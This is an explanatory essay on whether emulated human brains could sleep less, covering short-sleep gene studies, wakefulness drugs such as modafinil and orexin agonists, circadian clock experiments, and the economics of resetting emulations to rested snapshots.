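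The first variant linked to short sleep, in a gene called DEC2, was found in two members of one family, who slept 6.25 hours on average. Researchers later linked short sleep to variants of ADRB1, NPSR1 and GRM1, three genes for receptors that pick up chemical signals between neurons. In 2025 another team linked it to a variant of SIK3, based on one short sleeper.

Mice with these variants also generally sleep less, but only slightly. Panchin and Kovalzon report that the ADRB1 mice sleep about 55 minutes less a day. *Circadian Regulation in Diurnal Mammals* describes the effect in such mice as subtle, at most about 6%, and absent in some cases. Human short sleepers sleep 25–50% less than eight hours a night, so the mice reproduce only a small part of the trait.

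### Carriers who sleep normally

In *The impact of Mendelian sleep and circadian genetic variants*, Weedon, Jones and colleagues (2022) started instead with the variants and looked up how long the carriers slept. Most of their data came from UK Biobank, whose participants had not joined because of their sleep.

| Gene | Sleep in the original families | Carriers in UK Biobank | Average sleep they reported | Share reporting six hours or less |
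|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADRB1 | 4–6 hours | 69 | 7.1 hours | 23% |
| DEC2 | 6.25 hours | 10 | 7.3 hours | 10% |
| GRM1, first variant | 4–6 hours | 67 | 7.1 hours | 28% |
| GRM1, second variant | 4–6 hours | 3 | 8.0 hours | 0% |
| NPSR1 | 4–6 hours | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| None of these variants | Not applicable | About 166,000 | 7.2 hours | 24% |

None of the differences between carriers and other people was significant. Fifteen of the ADRB1 carriers also wore wrist monitors, and even the one who slept least averaged almost seven hours.

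The result for ADRB1 is hard to dismiss. The 95% confidence interval for the carriers' average sleep runs from 6.9 to 7.3 hours, so the variant is very unlikely to shorten sleep by even one hour in most people. The same methods did detect a large effect in people with a disabled copy of PER2, a circadian clock gene, who slept almost an hour earlier than others. The evidence on DEC2 is weaker because there were only ten carriers, and the study provides no evidence on NPSR1 or SIK3.

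Weedon and colleagues do not conclude that the original reports were wrong. Other genes may have strengthened the variants' effects in those families, or the families' environment may have played a part. But some of the variants may have nothing to do with short sleep. The ADRB1 finding was based on six short sleepers in one family, and close relatives share many rare variants, so all six could easily share an irrelevant one.

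Natural short sleepers could exist even if none of these genes affects how much sleep people need. Anyone who wants to emulate one would have to measure candidates' sleep and performance over many weeks, because a genetic test could pick someone who needs eight hours.

### Rested, or only feeling rested?

*Circadian Regulation in Diurnal Mammals* reports that natural short sleepers are less sleepy by day, cope better with stress and have fewer symptoms of depression than their relatives. This is encouraging but mostly concerns how people feel, and two weeks of short nights can badly impair attention in people who feel only slightly sleepy.

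The best test of performance is a 2014 study in which Renata Pellegrino and colleagues kept one pair of non-identical twins awake for 38 hours. One twin carried a DEC2 variant, different from the first family's, and normally slept about an hour less than the other. That twin had fewer lapses of attention during the sleepless night and needed less sleep to recover. Non-identical twins differ in many genes, so DEC2 may not be the reason.

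Researchers do not seem to have tested carriers on the abilities that would matter most for an emulated researcher, such as adapting when the rules of a task reverse or resisting a chance to cheat. Someone who is good at staying attentive may still do poorly at these.

The twins are also the main human evidence that sleep can be more efficient. *The new science of sleep* reports that the short-sleeping twin had stronger slow waves on all three nights in the laboratory, which may mean that each hour of deep sleep achieved more. Slow waves also get stronger when somebody is short of sleep, so this twin may instead have been more tired. The smaller need for recovery sleep is evidence against that explanation, but one pair of twins is not enough to rule it out.

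Two of the mouse experiments suggest that a brain can get by on less sleep. The SIK3 mice slept less and had stronger slow waves. In 2019 Lijuan Xing and colleagues reported that mice with the NPSR1 variant also slept less, and were protected from the memory problems that sleep deprivation caused in ordinary mice. The NPSR1 result is some of the better evidence, though it concerns one kind of memory in mice.

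A stronger drive to stay awake could be a simpler explanation for why DEC2 carriers sleep less, but it would not explain why their short nights did so little harm. DEC2 normally limits the production of orexin, a chemical messenger that keeps the brain awake, and the variant seems to allow more of it to be made. *The new science of sleep* points out that staying awake longer should build up more adenosine and increase the need for recovery, yet the short-sleeping twin needed less recovery.

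### Three ways to stay awake

Drugs can also strengthen the drive to stay awake. Caffeine blocks adenosine's receptors but leaves the adenosine itself in place.

Modafinil, which doctors prescribe for narcolepsy, acts mainly on dopamine. After a neuron releases dopamine, a transporter protein normally pumps it back into the cell. Modafinil blocks the transporter, so the dopamine stays outside the cell longer and keeps stimulating nearby neurons.

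The newest drugs imitate orexin. A small group of neurons in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, releases orexin onto many of the systems that keep the brain awake, including those that use noradrenaline and histamine. People with narcolepsy type 1 have lost most of these neurons. They struggle to stay awake, and a strong emotion such as amusement can suddenly weaken their muscles. Orexin cannot pass from the blood into the brain, so chemists designed small molecules that enter the brain and activate one of orexin's two receptors.

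*Orexin 2 receptor–selective agonist danavorexton improves narcolepsy phenotype in a mouse model* (Evans, Kimura and colleagues, 2022) reports that danavorexton also woke normal mice during their usual sleeping hours. Narcoleptic mice responded to about a third of the dose. An orexin drug can therefore keep a brain awake even when that brain already has plenty of orexin.

### Alert, but not necessarily wise

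In *Performance and alertness effects of caffeine, dextroamphetamine, and modafinil during sleep deprivation* (2005), 48 healthy adults stayed awake for 85 hours. After 64 hours, each took a large dose of caffeine, amphetamine or modafinil, or a placebo. All three drugs improved reaction speed and alertness, but results on more complex tests of thinking were mixed.

In 2012 William Killgore and colleagues tested judgment more directly. They gave the same three drugs to people who had been awake for about two days, then had them play the Iowa Gambling Task. Players draw cards from four decks and have to learn that the two with the biggest prizes lose money in the long run. The drugs improved alertness and reaction time, but those who took them chose no better than people who had taken a placebo.

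How much a drug improves attention depends on the test. In *Effects of modafinil and caffeine on night-time vigilance of air force crewmembers*, both drugs helped more on the simple vigilance test than on a harder tracking task. The researchers suggest that a more challenging task may itself motivate people to stay awake, leaving less for a drug to improve.

Modafinil can also distort people's judgment of their own work. In *Self-monitoring cognitive performance during sleep-deprivation*, Baranski and Pigeau (1997) compared actual and self-estimated performance in an experiment in which 41 military volunteers worked for 64 hours without sleep. The volunteers received modafinil, amphetamine or a placebo at three points. Those on modafinil overestimated their performance, especially two to four hours after a dose.

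Modafinil improved the participants' work, but it raised their confidence by more than their results justified. This finding comes from one trial at a fairly high dose (300 milligrams), so it may not apply to every user. Still, such overconfidence would be awkward in practice, because people usually take the drug just before they have something important to do.

In *Stable interindividual differences in modafinil's effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation*, participants similarly tended to think it would be safer for them to fly an aircraft on modafinil than on a placebo. They might have been right, but their confidence is poor evidence for it. After the long period awake had ended, they felt sleepier if they had taken modafinil than if they had taken the placebo, so the drug had apparently postponed some of their sleepiness rather than removed it.

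### Orexin drugs reach the market

Oveporexton, the first drug to imitate orexin, is now on sale. The FDA (2026), the American drug regulator, approved it on 5 August for adults with narcolepsy type 1. China had approved it in July, and Japan followed later in August. Kuntz (2026) reports in *Oveporexton Now Available* that American patients could get it on prescription by 12 November.

Its rivals are still in trials. *Orexin-2 Receptor Agonists in Narcolepsy* (Alzahrani and Harbi, 2026) lists alixorexton in phase 3, the last stage before approval, and cleminorexton in a combined phase 2 and 3 trial. Several others are at earlier stages. An older candidate, firazorexton, kept patients awake very effectively, but its developers abandoned it after it injured some people's livers. No regulator has approved any of these drugs for healthy people who want to sleep less.

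Companies have nevertheless tested them on healthy people, because volunteers who have missed a night's sleep are a convenient substitute for sleepy patients. The usual measure is the maintenance of wakefulness test, in which people recline in a dim room with nothing to do and try to stay awake for 40 minutes.

NeurologyLive's *Takeda's TAK-861 Shows Promise in Improving Wakefulness in Phase 1 Trial* describes a test of oveporexton on 11 men who stayed up all night. On average, they stayed awake about 18 minutes longer on a low dose than on a placebo and 19 minutes longer on a high one, and they felt less sleepy. Most stayed awake through all four sessions on the drug, while only one did on the placebo. However, even the low dose was five times the maximum daily dose now allowed for patients.

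Cleminorexton had a similar effect. Hartman and Kong report in *Phase 1 Clinical Data with Orexin Receptor 2 (OX2R) Agonist, ORX750* that sleep-deprived volunteers stayed awake for an average of 37.9 minutes on the highest dose, 22.6 minutes longer than on a placebo. Meglio (2025) reports in *Orexin Agents ORX750 and ORX142 Show Promising Early Phase 1 and 2 Data* that ORX142, another drug from the same company, also kept sleep-deprived volunteers awake.

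These are large effects, but they show only that the volunteers could stay awake. The published results do not cover their judgment, their honesty or what they remembered the following week. In people with narcolepsy, oveporexton also improved attention, memory and planning. Alzahrani and Harbi caution that these patients may have improved only because they were less sleepy. The drug was also restoring a signal that their brains lacked.

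The side effects suggest that the drug promotes wakefulness without replacing sleep. More than half of the patients in the main trials developed insomnia, compared with 1% on a placebo, although they took both daily doses early in the day. For most of them it passed within a week. Half of a dose is still in the body 23 hours later, so some of the drug is still promoting wakefulness at bedtime. Many patients wanted to sleep and could not, whereas patients on a drug that replaced sleep might be expected to sleep less without missing it.

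### Do people sleep more than they need to?

Sleep may not have to be sped up if part of it is unnecessary, as the blogger Alexey Guzey argued in a 2022 essay, *Theses on Sleep*. Guzey had cut his sleep from about seven and a half hours a night to just under six for half a year and reported being only slightly sleepier. The essay compares modern sleep to junk food, arguing that warm, quiet bedrooms are so comfortable that people sleep more than is good for them. It also compares losing a night's sleep to fasting or hard exercise, which feel bad at the time but may be good for the body.

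Guzey uses the ADRB1 family as evidence, arguing that sleep probably does many things and that a single mutation is unlikely to make all of them a quarter more efficient. Guzey thinks it more likely that the mutation just keeps people awake, and that they never needed the hours they lost. The reasoning is sensible, but it depends on the mutation shortening sleep, which Weedon and colleagues' results later made doubtful. It also assumes that nothing else about the carriers changed, and nobody has tested them thoroughly enough to know.

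The essay also cites a study of three groups of hunter-gatherers and farmers without electricity, who slept about six and a half hours a night. That figure excludes time awake during the night. The groups averaged between 6.9 and 8.5 hours from first falling asleep to finally waking up, which is closer to what most people mean when they say how long they sleep.

Guzey has a stronger case when he complains that many sleep experiments are small and that few researchers publish their plans in advance, which makes it easier to report only the results that look impressive. One reader asked why the essay then relied on even weaker evidence. Another replied that six unselected coin tosses can tell you more than a hundred chosen by someone who wants you to think the coin favors heads.

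That is a good defence of unselected evidence, but much of Guzey's evidence is selected. The essay cites champion solo sailors who sleep about five hours a day while racing, and a physicist who barely slept while making a Nobel-winning discovery. Sailors and physicists who slept as little and failed are less likely to appear in an essay.

Guzey also tried sleeping four hours a night for about two weeks and found no decline in mental ability. People respond so differently to short sleep that this result may not apply to most others. Some readers said a single six-hour night left them struggling to concentrate. Guzey accepts that sleepy people shouldn't drive and takes naps when tired, so the essay is a case for sleeping somewhat less, not for eliminating sleep.

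### What could an emulator copy?

The drugs would be the easiest thing to copy. In an emulation detailed enough to include these chemicals, engineers could block the adenosine receptors or activate the orexin receptors by changing a few numbers. They could also switch the effect off at bedtime, avoiding the insomnia caused by a drug lingering in the body. But the emulation would get the same effects as people do, with better attention for a while, possibly along with too much confidence and no improvement in judgment. Its synapses and memories would presumably still need whatever sleep does for them.

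A detailed model could include one of the gene variants, because the variants change how receptors and other proteins behave, but the UK Biobank results suggest that this would not shorten sleep in most brains.

Emulating a person who already thrives on little sleep is more promising, because nobody would have to know why they need so little. Someone who sleeps five hours is awake for 19 hours a day instead of 16, so their emulation would supply about 19% more waking time for the same computing. Sponsors would need to test such a person's judgment, mood and learning as well as their attention, and rule out mild hypomania.

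An emulation like this could also show whether sleep can do its work faster. Its operators could measure how much its synapses weakened and how many memories it replayed in each hour of sleep, then compare it with the emulation of someone who needs eight hours. If it did as much in five hours as the other did in eight, engineers would have a reason to look for the cause and try it in other emulations. If it did less and still performed well for months, that would support Guzey's view, at least for that brain.

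## How long should a fast mind's day be?

A fast emulation's day should probably last about 24 subjective hours, because a faithfully copied circadian clock would keep close to that period however fast the computer ran. With the right lighting, most people can adjust to a day half an hour shorter or longer, and some can adjust to one two hours longer. Much longer days put sleep out of step with the clock or require staying awake for very long periods. Engineers could try stopping the clock, but the emulation would still need to sleep.

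### A sun that rises every 86 seconds

The brain's main clock is the suprachiasmatic nucleus, a small cluster of neurons in the hypothalamus. Feedback loops among its genes produce a rhythm of roughly 24 hours, and light entering the eyes keeps that rhythm in step with the day. In an emulation, this rhythm would run in subjective time. At a speed factor of 1,000, an emulation that watched the real sky through a camera would see about 500 subjective days of light, then about 500 of darkness. Its virtual world would need its own sun, rising every 86.4 seconds of clock time.

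Without that sun, the clock would drift. The average human clock runs about 11 minutes slow each day, so after about 67 subjective days, or 96 minutes in the outside world, it would promote sleep at midday.

Designers could also supply a virtual sun that the emulation's circadian clock cannot detect. Light reaches this clock largely through special light-sensitive cells in the retina. If designers fed images straight into the visual cortex, the emulation would see each sunrise, but its clock would drift, as it does in many blind people. The clock also stops whenever the computation pauses, so if the virtual sun kept moving, the emulation would resume with jet lag.

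### Losing count in a cave

In July 1962 Michel Siffre, a 23-year-old French geologist, went to live in an Alpine cave for 63 days without a clock or calendar. He telephoned a team at the entrance when he woke, ate and went to bed, but the team never called back or mentioned the time. In *Caveman* (Foer and Siffre, 2008), Siffre recalls being told on 14 September that the experiment was over, when he believed it was only 20 August. His count had fallen 25 days behind, even though his sleep cycle had stayed fairly close to a normal day, averaging about 24 and a half hours. *Timeless spaces* (Hussey, 2023) gives a smaller error, 42 "physiological days" against 58 real ones.

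Siffre misjudged short periods as well. He regularly tried to count to 120 at one number a second, and it took him five minutes.

Company does not seem to prevent people from losing track of time. In *Living without Light–Dark Cycle*, Gabel, Delaunay and colleagues describe 14 people who spent 40 days together in a French cave in 2021. The stay felt more like 29 days to the group, according to WBUR (2021). Siffre thinks that people underground forget what they did a day or two earlier because nothing changes. An emulation working on one problem in an unchanging virtual office might also lose track of time. A calendar on the wall would fix this, but the emulation would have to trust whoever controlled it. An operator who slowed the calendar could get months of extra work without the emulation noticing.

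Siffre went underground again in 1972, for 205 days in Texas. During two periods he sometimes stayed awake for 36 hours and then slept for 12, and he could not tell these days from ordinary ones. Other people he had sent into caves had done the same. One slept for so long that the team feared he was dead, until they heard him snore in the thirty-fourth hour. The French army paid for some of this research because it hoped to double the time a soldier could stay awake.

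*Expedition Cognition*, a review of cave research, considers these studies mainly of historical interest because they had very few participants and poor controls. Siffre noticed nothing, but this is also weak evidence that 48-hour days are harmless, since people on short sleep often don't notice how impaired they are.

### When sleep and temperature separate

Jürgen Aschoff and Rütger Wever studied far more people, in an underground bunker at Andechs, Germany. Between 1964 and 1989, 447 volunteers lived there without any sign of the time outside, and many chose when to sleep and turn on the lights. They typically settled into days of about 25 hours, with sleep and body temperature following the same rhythm.

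In some volunteers, the sleep and temperature cycles came to have different lengths. *Stories from a life studying circadian rhythms and sleep* (Eastman, 2023) shows one volunteer whose sleep cycle lengthened to 33.4 hours while the temperature cycle stayed close to a day. Aschoff and Wever concluded that people have two clocks, one for temperature and one for sleep. Eastman, then a graduate student, wrote a computer model that produced the same pattern with only one clock. Her work helped inspire the two-process model, which also has a single clock.

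In that model, the sleep cycle has a natural period, and the clock can hold it to one sleep a day only if the two periods are close enough. *The complexity and commonness of the two-process model of sleep regulation* (Skeldon and Dijk, 2025) explains that raising the upper threshold, for example, lengthens the natural period. If it gets too long, the sleep cycle no longer stays in step with the clock, and the model can settle into one sleep every two days, as Siffre sometimes did. An emulation that chose its own bedtimes and controlled its own lights would live much as the bunker volunteers did, and its days might lengthen in the same way.

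### Why 25 hours was too long

The volunteers' lamps distorted the result by making each day a little longer. Light delays the clock if it comes before the daily low point in body temperature, late in the night, and advances it if it comes after. The volunteers kept their lamps on until they went to bed, then slept through many of the hours when light would have advanced their clocks.

The remedy dates back to 1938, when Nathaniel Kleitman and a student, Bruce Richardson, spent 32 days in Mammoth Cave in Kentucky trying to live on a 28-hour day. Richardson's temperature rhythm moved towards the new schedule, but Kleitman's hardly changed. Charles Czeisler and colleagues used the same day length, in much dimmer light, for *Stability, precision, and near-24-hour period of the human circadian pacemaker* (1999). They sent 24 people to bed four hours later each day for about three and a half weeks.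 The clock cannot follow such a schedule, so light and sleep fall at every stage of its cycle and their effects on it largely cancel out.

The body clocks had an average period of 24.18 hours in both young and older people, and nearly 90% were between 24.00 and 24.35. One young man followed three schedules. His temperature rhythm had a period of 24.29 hours on 20-hour days and 24.28 on 28-hour days, but 25.07 when he chose his own hours in brighter light. The light very likely caused most of the difference.

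The average length of the human circadian cycle is still somewhat uncertain. It is 24.50 hours in blind people whose clocks run freely and 24.15 in sighted people on forced schedules, according to Usmani, Dijk and Skeldon (2024), in *Mathematical Analysis of Light-sensitivity Related Challenges in Assessment of the Intrinsic Period*. The forced schedules may give slightly low figures, or years of living by the sun may shorten sighted people's cycles. *The interindividual variability of sleep timing and circadian phase in humans* also reports a small difference between the sexes, with averages of 24.09 hours for women and 24.19 for men. All these averages are within about half an hour of 24 hours, so choosing between them would make little difference to the design of a virtual day.

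### How far can people adjust?

In dim light, people cannot adjust even to the Martian day of 24.65 hours. *Plasticity of the Intrinsic Period of the Human Circadian Timing System* (Scheer, Wright et al., 2007) found that they can with moderately bright light, about 450 lux. Light in the second half of the waking day kept people's clocks in step with 24.65-hour days, and light in the first half kept them in step with 23.5-hour days. The clocks ran about six minutes a day slower after the long days than after the short ones, so the clock's own period can change, but only slightly.

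Some people can adjust to a 26-hour day. Eastman tried one at home, with black vinyl over the bedroom windows, and her temperature rhythm followed, though a colleague's did not. Eastman, an extreme night owl, found herself sleepy at bedtime and alert on waking, which was a welcome change. In a later experiment, most people who got bright light in the evening and avoided it in the morning adjusted to 26 hours. Shorter days are harder to adjust to. According to *Amplitude Reduction and Phase Shifts of Melatonin, Cortisol and Other Circadian Rhythms*, moderate light could not keep people's clocks in step with a schedule that moved two hours earlier each day, though bright light helped. Submariners who worked an 18-hour routine for six weeks kept a hormone rhythm of 24.27 hours.

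NASA's experience with its Mars rovers suggests that even a small change in day length can be tiring. *The Effects of the Mars Exploration Rovers (MER) Work Schedule Regime* reports that staff who worked by Martian time in 2004 had longer shifts and slept less. When managers asked to continue the schedule past the ninetieth Martian day, the staff voted no, according to Scientific American's *Step into the Twilight Zone*. But they were living under the Earth's sun, among people on 24-hour days. An emulation would have no sunrise that conflicted with its schedule, and giving it bright light to help it adjust would cost its operators almost nothing.

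### Enough sleep at the wrong time

A full night's sleep may not be enough if it comes at the wrong time. Wright, Hull and colleagues (2006), in *Sleep and wakefulness out of phase with internal biological time impairs learning*, kept people in a laboratory for more than a month on days of 24.0 or 24.6 hours. Learning was impaired when people's sleep and waking were out of phase with their internal clock. This is worrying for an emulated researcher, because a day only 36 minutes too long could gradually produce the same mismatch.

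On a 28-hour day, sleep and the body clock fall out of step much faster. By the fourth day, sleep starts 12 hours away from the rise in the hormone melatonin that normally marks the start of the biological night, according to *Disruption of daily rhythms in gene expression*. People also tend to sleep worse when this happens, so researchers cannot easily separate the effect of bad timing from that of lost sleep.

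There is less evidence about mood. Diekman and Bose (2022) mention depressive symptoms and aggression among the problems associated with poorly timed sleep. These are correlations, and unhappiness may also cause people to keep irregular hours.

### Three possible days

The two-process model can show how a longer day would affect sleep pressure. Suppose the emulation spends W hours awake and Z hours asleep in every cycle. After a few cycles, the pressure at bedtime settles at:

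S at bedtime = (1 − A) / (1 − A · B), where A = e^(−W/18.2) and B = e^(−Z/4.2)

Multiplying the result by B gives the pressure on waking. The last column of the table uses the average limit of 15.84 waking hours from the 14-night experiment in Pennsylvania.

| Subjective day | Hours awake | Hours asleep | S on waking | S at bedtime | Waking hours over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 16 | 8 | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.2 |
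| 28 hours | 18.7 | 9.3 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 2.8 |
| 48 hours, one third asleep | 32 | 16 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 16.2 |
| 48 hours, on Siffre's pattern | 36 | 12 | 0.05 | 0.87 | 20.2 |

With the standard values Skeldon and Dijk use, the clock moves the upper threshold between 0.55 and 0.79. On the 28-hour day, sleep pressure at bedtime is only slightly higher than normal, but bedtime comes nearly four hours later by the clock each cycle. Sometimes the threshold would be near 0.55, which the pressure reaches after about 13 hours awake, so the emulation would have to fight sleep for more than five hours. At other times the threshold would be near 0.79, and the emulation would lie awake at bedtime.

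A 48-hour day could stay in step with the circadian clock because it spans two full cycles, but the emulation would have to work through every other night. Its sleep pressure would pass even the highest threshold after about 28 hours. On Siffre's pattern, it would struggle to stay awake for the last eight hours of each 36-hour waking spell.

A longer day saves no computing if the emulation sleeps for a third of the time. Siffre's pattern would provide 12.5% more waking time for the same computing, but it would put the emulation about ten hours over the limit for every 24, compared with roughly four for the people in Pennsylvania who slept four hours a night. This comparison is rough, because twelve hours of sleep might repair more of the damage than four, but it gives operators little reason to try the pattern.

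Sleep pressure would peak at only 0.47 in a shorter day with eight hours awake and four asleep. But one of the two sleeps in every 24 hours would fall when the circadian clock promotes wakefulness, so operators might be tempted to stop the clock.

### Stopping or rewriting the clock

In the model, stopping the clock holds both thresholds constant. If the upper threshold is H and the lower is L, the emulation stays awake for 18.2 · ln((1 − L)/(1 − H)) hours and sleeps for 4.2 · ln(H/L) hours. Both durations depend on when the clock stops, because that determines H and L.

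| Where the clock stops | H | L | Hours awake | Hours asleep | Share of time asleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midway between its extremes | 0.67 | 0.17 | 16.8 | 5.8 | 26% |
| At its high point, in the early evening | 0.79 | 0.29 | 22.2 | 4.2 | 16% |
| At its low point, in the early morning | 0.55 | 0.05 | 13.6 | 10.1 | 43% |

A modeller who left out gene activity might accidentally stop an emulation's body clock at the time of day when the original brain was preserved. If that was early morning, the emulation would be sleepy for much of its life.

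With its clock stopped in the early evening, the emulation would sleep less, but only because it would wake with more of its sleep pressure left. The model gives no reason to think that four hours of sleep would be enough for its memories or synapses. Skeldon and Dijk also point out that nobody has found physical counterparts for the threshold levels, which modellers chose to match how people sleep.

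The evidence from animals is limited. When researchers destroyed the suprachiasmatic nucleus, the brain's daily clock, in squirrel monkeys, which sleep at night as people do, the monkeys lost their daily rhythm of sleep and waking but still needed sleep. A model of such an animal by Andrew Phillips and colleagues alternated between sleep and waking about every five hours. Skeldon and Dijk think the clock mainly helps to keep the brain awake through most of the day. If so, an emulation without one might be unable to work for 16 hours at a stretch, though it might do well on several short shifts.

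Engineers might instead change the clock's speed. *Chronotype Genetic Variant in PER2 is Associated with Intrinsic Circadian Period* links a variant of one clock gene to the length of the human cycle, so the period can differ without the clock breaking down. But in people, a small change in period can cause a larger shift in when the body's day begins, according to *Theoretical chronobiology of circadian timing*. A clock slowed to 28 hours would match a 28-hour day, but it would not slow the build-up of sleep pressure or reduce the extra hours awake.

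Changing the virtual day would be simpler. Operators could measure the period of the emulation's circadian clock and make the virtual day the same length, since the emulation's working hours need not match anyone else's. For most people the day would be very close to 24 hours, but a night owl like Eastman might be happier with 25.

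## Could an emulation be reset instead of sleeping?

Resetting an emulation to a rested snapshot would remove its tiredness without changing how its brain works, but it would also erase everything the emulation had learned since the snapshot was taken. For short jobs that leave nothing worth remembering, resetting could roughly double the work done with the same amount of computing. On a long research project, it would probably do more harm than good, because each restored copy would have to catch up by reading about the earlier work.

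### Copying the best hour of the day

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes a procedure in which operators would regularly save an emulation's state and identify the snapshot from when it was most productive. For each short task, they would run a copy from that snapshot, then delete it and give its computing power to the next copy. Because people's productivity varies a great deal with fatigue, distraction and boredom, and they do no work while asleep, Shulman thinks this might raise productivity severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour.

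Some tasks take longer than the peak lasts, perhaps because the worker has to read a lot first. In that case the operators would let one copy do the reading, take a new snapshot of that copy, and start more copies from the snapshot to do the work in short pieces.

The best snapshot may be hard to identify. An emulation that solves three problems quickly may be in an excellent state, or the problems may have been easy. Operators could check this by starting several copies from the same snapshot and giving them different problems. If they only counted output, they might pick a snapshot in which the emulation was mildly hypomanic, so they would also need to check the quality of the work.

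*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) imagines an economy that runs this way. Hanson calls an emulation an "em" and uses "spur" for a copy that starts work at the beginning of a day and ends or retires by the end of it. He expects spurs to do most of the work, often in tasks of about an hour. They would cut costs by a factor of two or three but lose the chance to learn from their work. Hanson also thinks emulations could afford to save a copy of themselves at least every five subjective minutes, so operators would have many snapshots to choose from.

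Fatigue explains only a small part of that saving. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) quotes Hanson's estimate that mental performance falls by about 0.1% for each minute of work and recovers by about 1% for each minute of rest. At those rates, an hour of work lowers performance by about 6%, which takes six minutes of rest to recover. A copy that runs for only an hour needs no break, so it does about 10% more work for the same computing. The rest of the saving must come from not simulating evenings and nights.

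Bostrom considers the same procedure in *Superintelligence* and says its main drawback is that the emulation forgets what it has learned. A customer service agent might only need to remember new information for 20 minutes, but an emulation could not write a book if it forgot each day's work. Bostrom therefore expects some emulations to run continuously, sleep included, to build up skills. The best of them would serve as templates for the short-lived copies. A typical copy might wake up remembering years of training, a holiday, a good night's sleep and a rousing speech. *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading guide to this part of the book, says that very short lives might be best for some jobs but not all.

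The most productive state might not be pleasant. Bostrom thinks it could be joyful eagerness, but it could also be an anxious determination to avoid mistakes. A person's anxious morning passes, but operators who chose such a morning as an emulation's snapshot might repeat it millions of times.

### How much would resetting save?

Hanson expects emulations to work about 12 hours in each subjective day. The computer also has to simulate the other 12 hours, so an emulation that sleeps does half an hour of work for each hour computed. Suppose that a copy runs for 12 hours and then ends, but needs b hours of briefing before it can start. Its work per hour computed is:

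(12 − b) / 12

This equals one half when b is 6, so resetting produces more work than sleeping if the briefing takes less than six hours, and less work if it takes longer.

| Briefing (hours) | Work (hours) | Work per hour computed | Relative to an emulation that works 12 hours a day and sleeps | Relative to one that works 16 hours a day and sleeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
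| 1 | 11 | 0.92 | 1.83 | 1.38 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The last column shows how much of the saving comes from sleep alone. An emulation that worked all its waking hours would have no leisure to cut, so resetting could raise its output by at most half. At the other extreme, a person who works eight hours a day is working for only a third of the hours computed, so replacing that person with copies could cut the computation per hour of work by a factor of three. This may explain the upper end of Hanson's range.

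Copies that run for less time leave less time for briefing. A one-hour copy breaks even with the 12-hour worker if its briefing takes 30 minutes, which is enough to explain a self-contained puzzle but not the state of a research field.

On a long project, the briefing would also grow. If each day's work added half an hour of reading for the next copy, the briefing would take six hours on the thirteenth day and the copy's whole life on the twenty-fifth. Good notes would delay this, but a researcher also learns things that are hard to write down, such as which results look suspicious.

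The break-even point does not account for lost skill either. An emulation that remembered its work and improved by 0.1% every day would double its output in about 693 subjective days, and would then match even a copy that needed no briefing. At a speed factor of 1,000, that takes less than 17 hours of clock time. Real skills do not improve at a constant rate forever, and operators could occasionally replace the snapshot with one from a more experienced emulation. But that emulation would have to gain its experience without being reset and, as far as anyone knows, would need to sleep.

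### One night's sleep for a thousand copies

A single night's sleep could serve any number of copies. Slate Star Codex gives the example of a surgeon who does five operations a day and carries nothing over to the next day. The operators let the emulated surgeon sleep once, save its rested state, and start a copy from that state every morning. The example is somewhat unrealistic, since surgeons learn from their operations and see their patients again afterwards.

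In another of the review's examples, a "trunk" emulation spends every day on holiday. Each morning the operators make a thousand copies of it, which work for 24 hours before the operators delete them. Every copy remembers a life of constant leisure, though nearly all the emulations running at any moment are at work. A 24-hour shift is too long, because it exceeds the average limit from the Pennsylvania experiment by about eight hours. If n copies work for 12 hours each and the trunk runs for 24 without working, the work per hour computed is:

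12n / (24 + 12n) = n / (n + 2)

Two copies do as much work per hour computed as an emulation that works for 12 hours and then sleeps. Ten copies give 0.83 hours of work per hour computed, and a thousand give 0.998, so one emulation's rest takes up almost none of the computing time when enough copies share it.

Sharing what the copies learn is much harder. A trunk that is always on holiday never gets better at the job. If it works too, it remembers its own 12 hours, but the thousand copies' 12,000 hours of experience are lost with them. Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* suggests letting hundreds of copies try different ways of learning a skill, then keeping the most successful one and copying it. Shulman proposes something similar. This would be a powerful way to train someone, but it keeps only one copy's experience and discards what the others learned.

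Nobody knows how to merge the copies instead. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson objects that there may be no easy way to combine copies adapted to different tasks. A single copy chosen for doing fairly well at everything might be much worse at each task than a specialist. A commenter in the *Superintelligence 18* discussion suggests adding one copy's memories to another, but does not know whether this is possible.

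The tiny network that judges berries shows why simply combining the changes can fail. Suppose a snapshot has a weight of 0.5 for red and 0 for round, so it scores both the round berry and the long one at 0.5. One copy learns that the round berry is safe, and another learns that the long berry is poisonous.

| Network | Weight for red | Weight for round | Score for the round berry (should be 1) | Score for the long berry (should be 0) |
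|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Copy that studied the round berry | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Copy that studied the long berry | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the two copies | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Snapshot plus both copies' changes | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Each copy classifies its own berry correctly, but both merged networks are exactly as uncertain about the round berry as the snapshot was. Engineers sometimes average large artificial networks that began as copies of one another, and this can work well. But a brain has far more ways to store a memory than a list of weights does, and two copies that learn the same fact may change different synapses.

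The copies could write reports for the trunk to read, which would require no new skills or technology. But if a thousand copies each wrote a report that took five minutes to read, the trunk would need about 83 hours to read them all. Reports are also much better for passing on facts than skills.

### Snapshots taken in the middle of a task

For longer tasks, Shulman suggests taking a new snapshot once a copy has learned what it needs. Unlike the simple version, this has the drawback of storing the copy's tiredness along with its knowledge. In the two-process model, sleep pressure rises from 0.09 on waking to about 0.35 after six hours of briefing, so every copy made from that snapshot starts work at the higher level.

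Tiredness still builds up if operators start each copy from a snapshot of the previous copy's final state. The last of sixteen one-hour copies run this way ends up no better rested than a single emulation that has worked for 16 hours. Resetting to the first snapshot would remove the tiredness, but also everything learned in those 16 hours. The emulation has to sleep if operators want to remove the tiredness and keep the learning.

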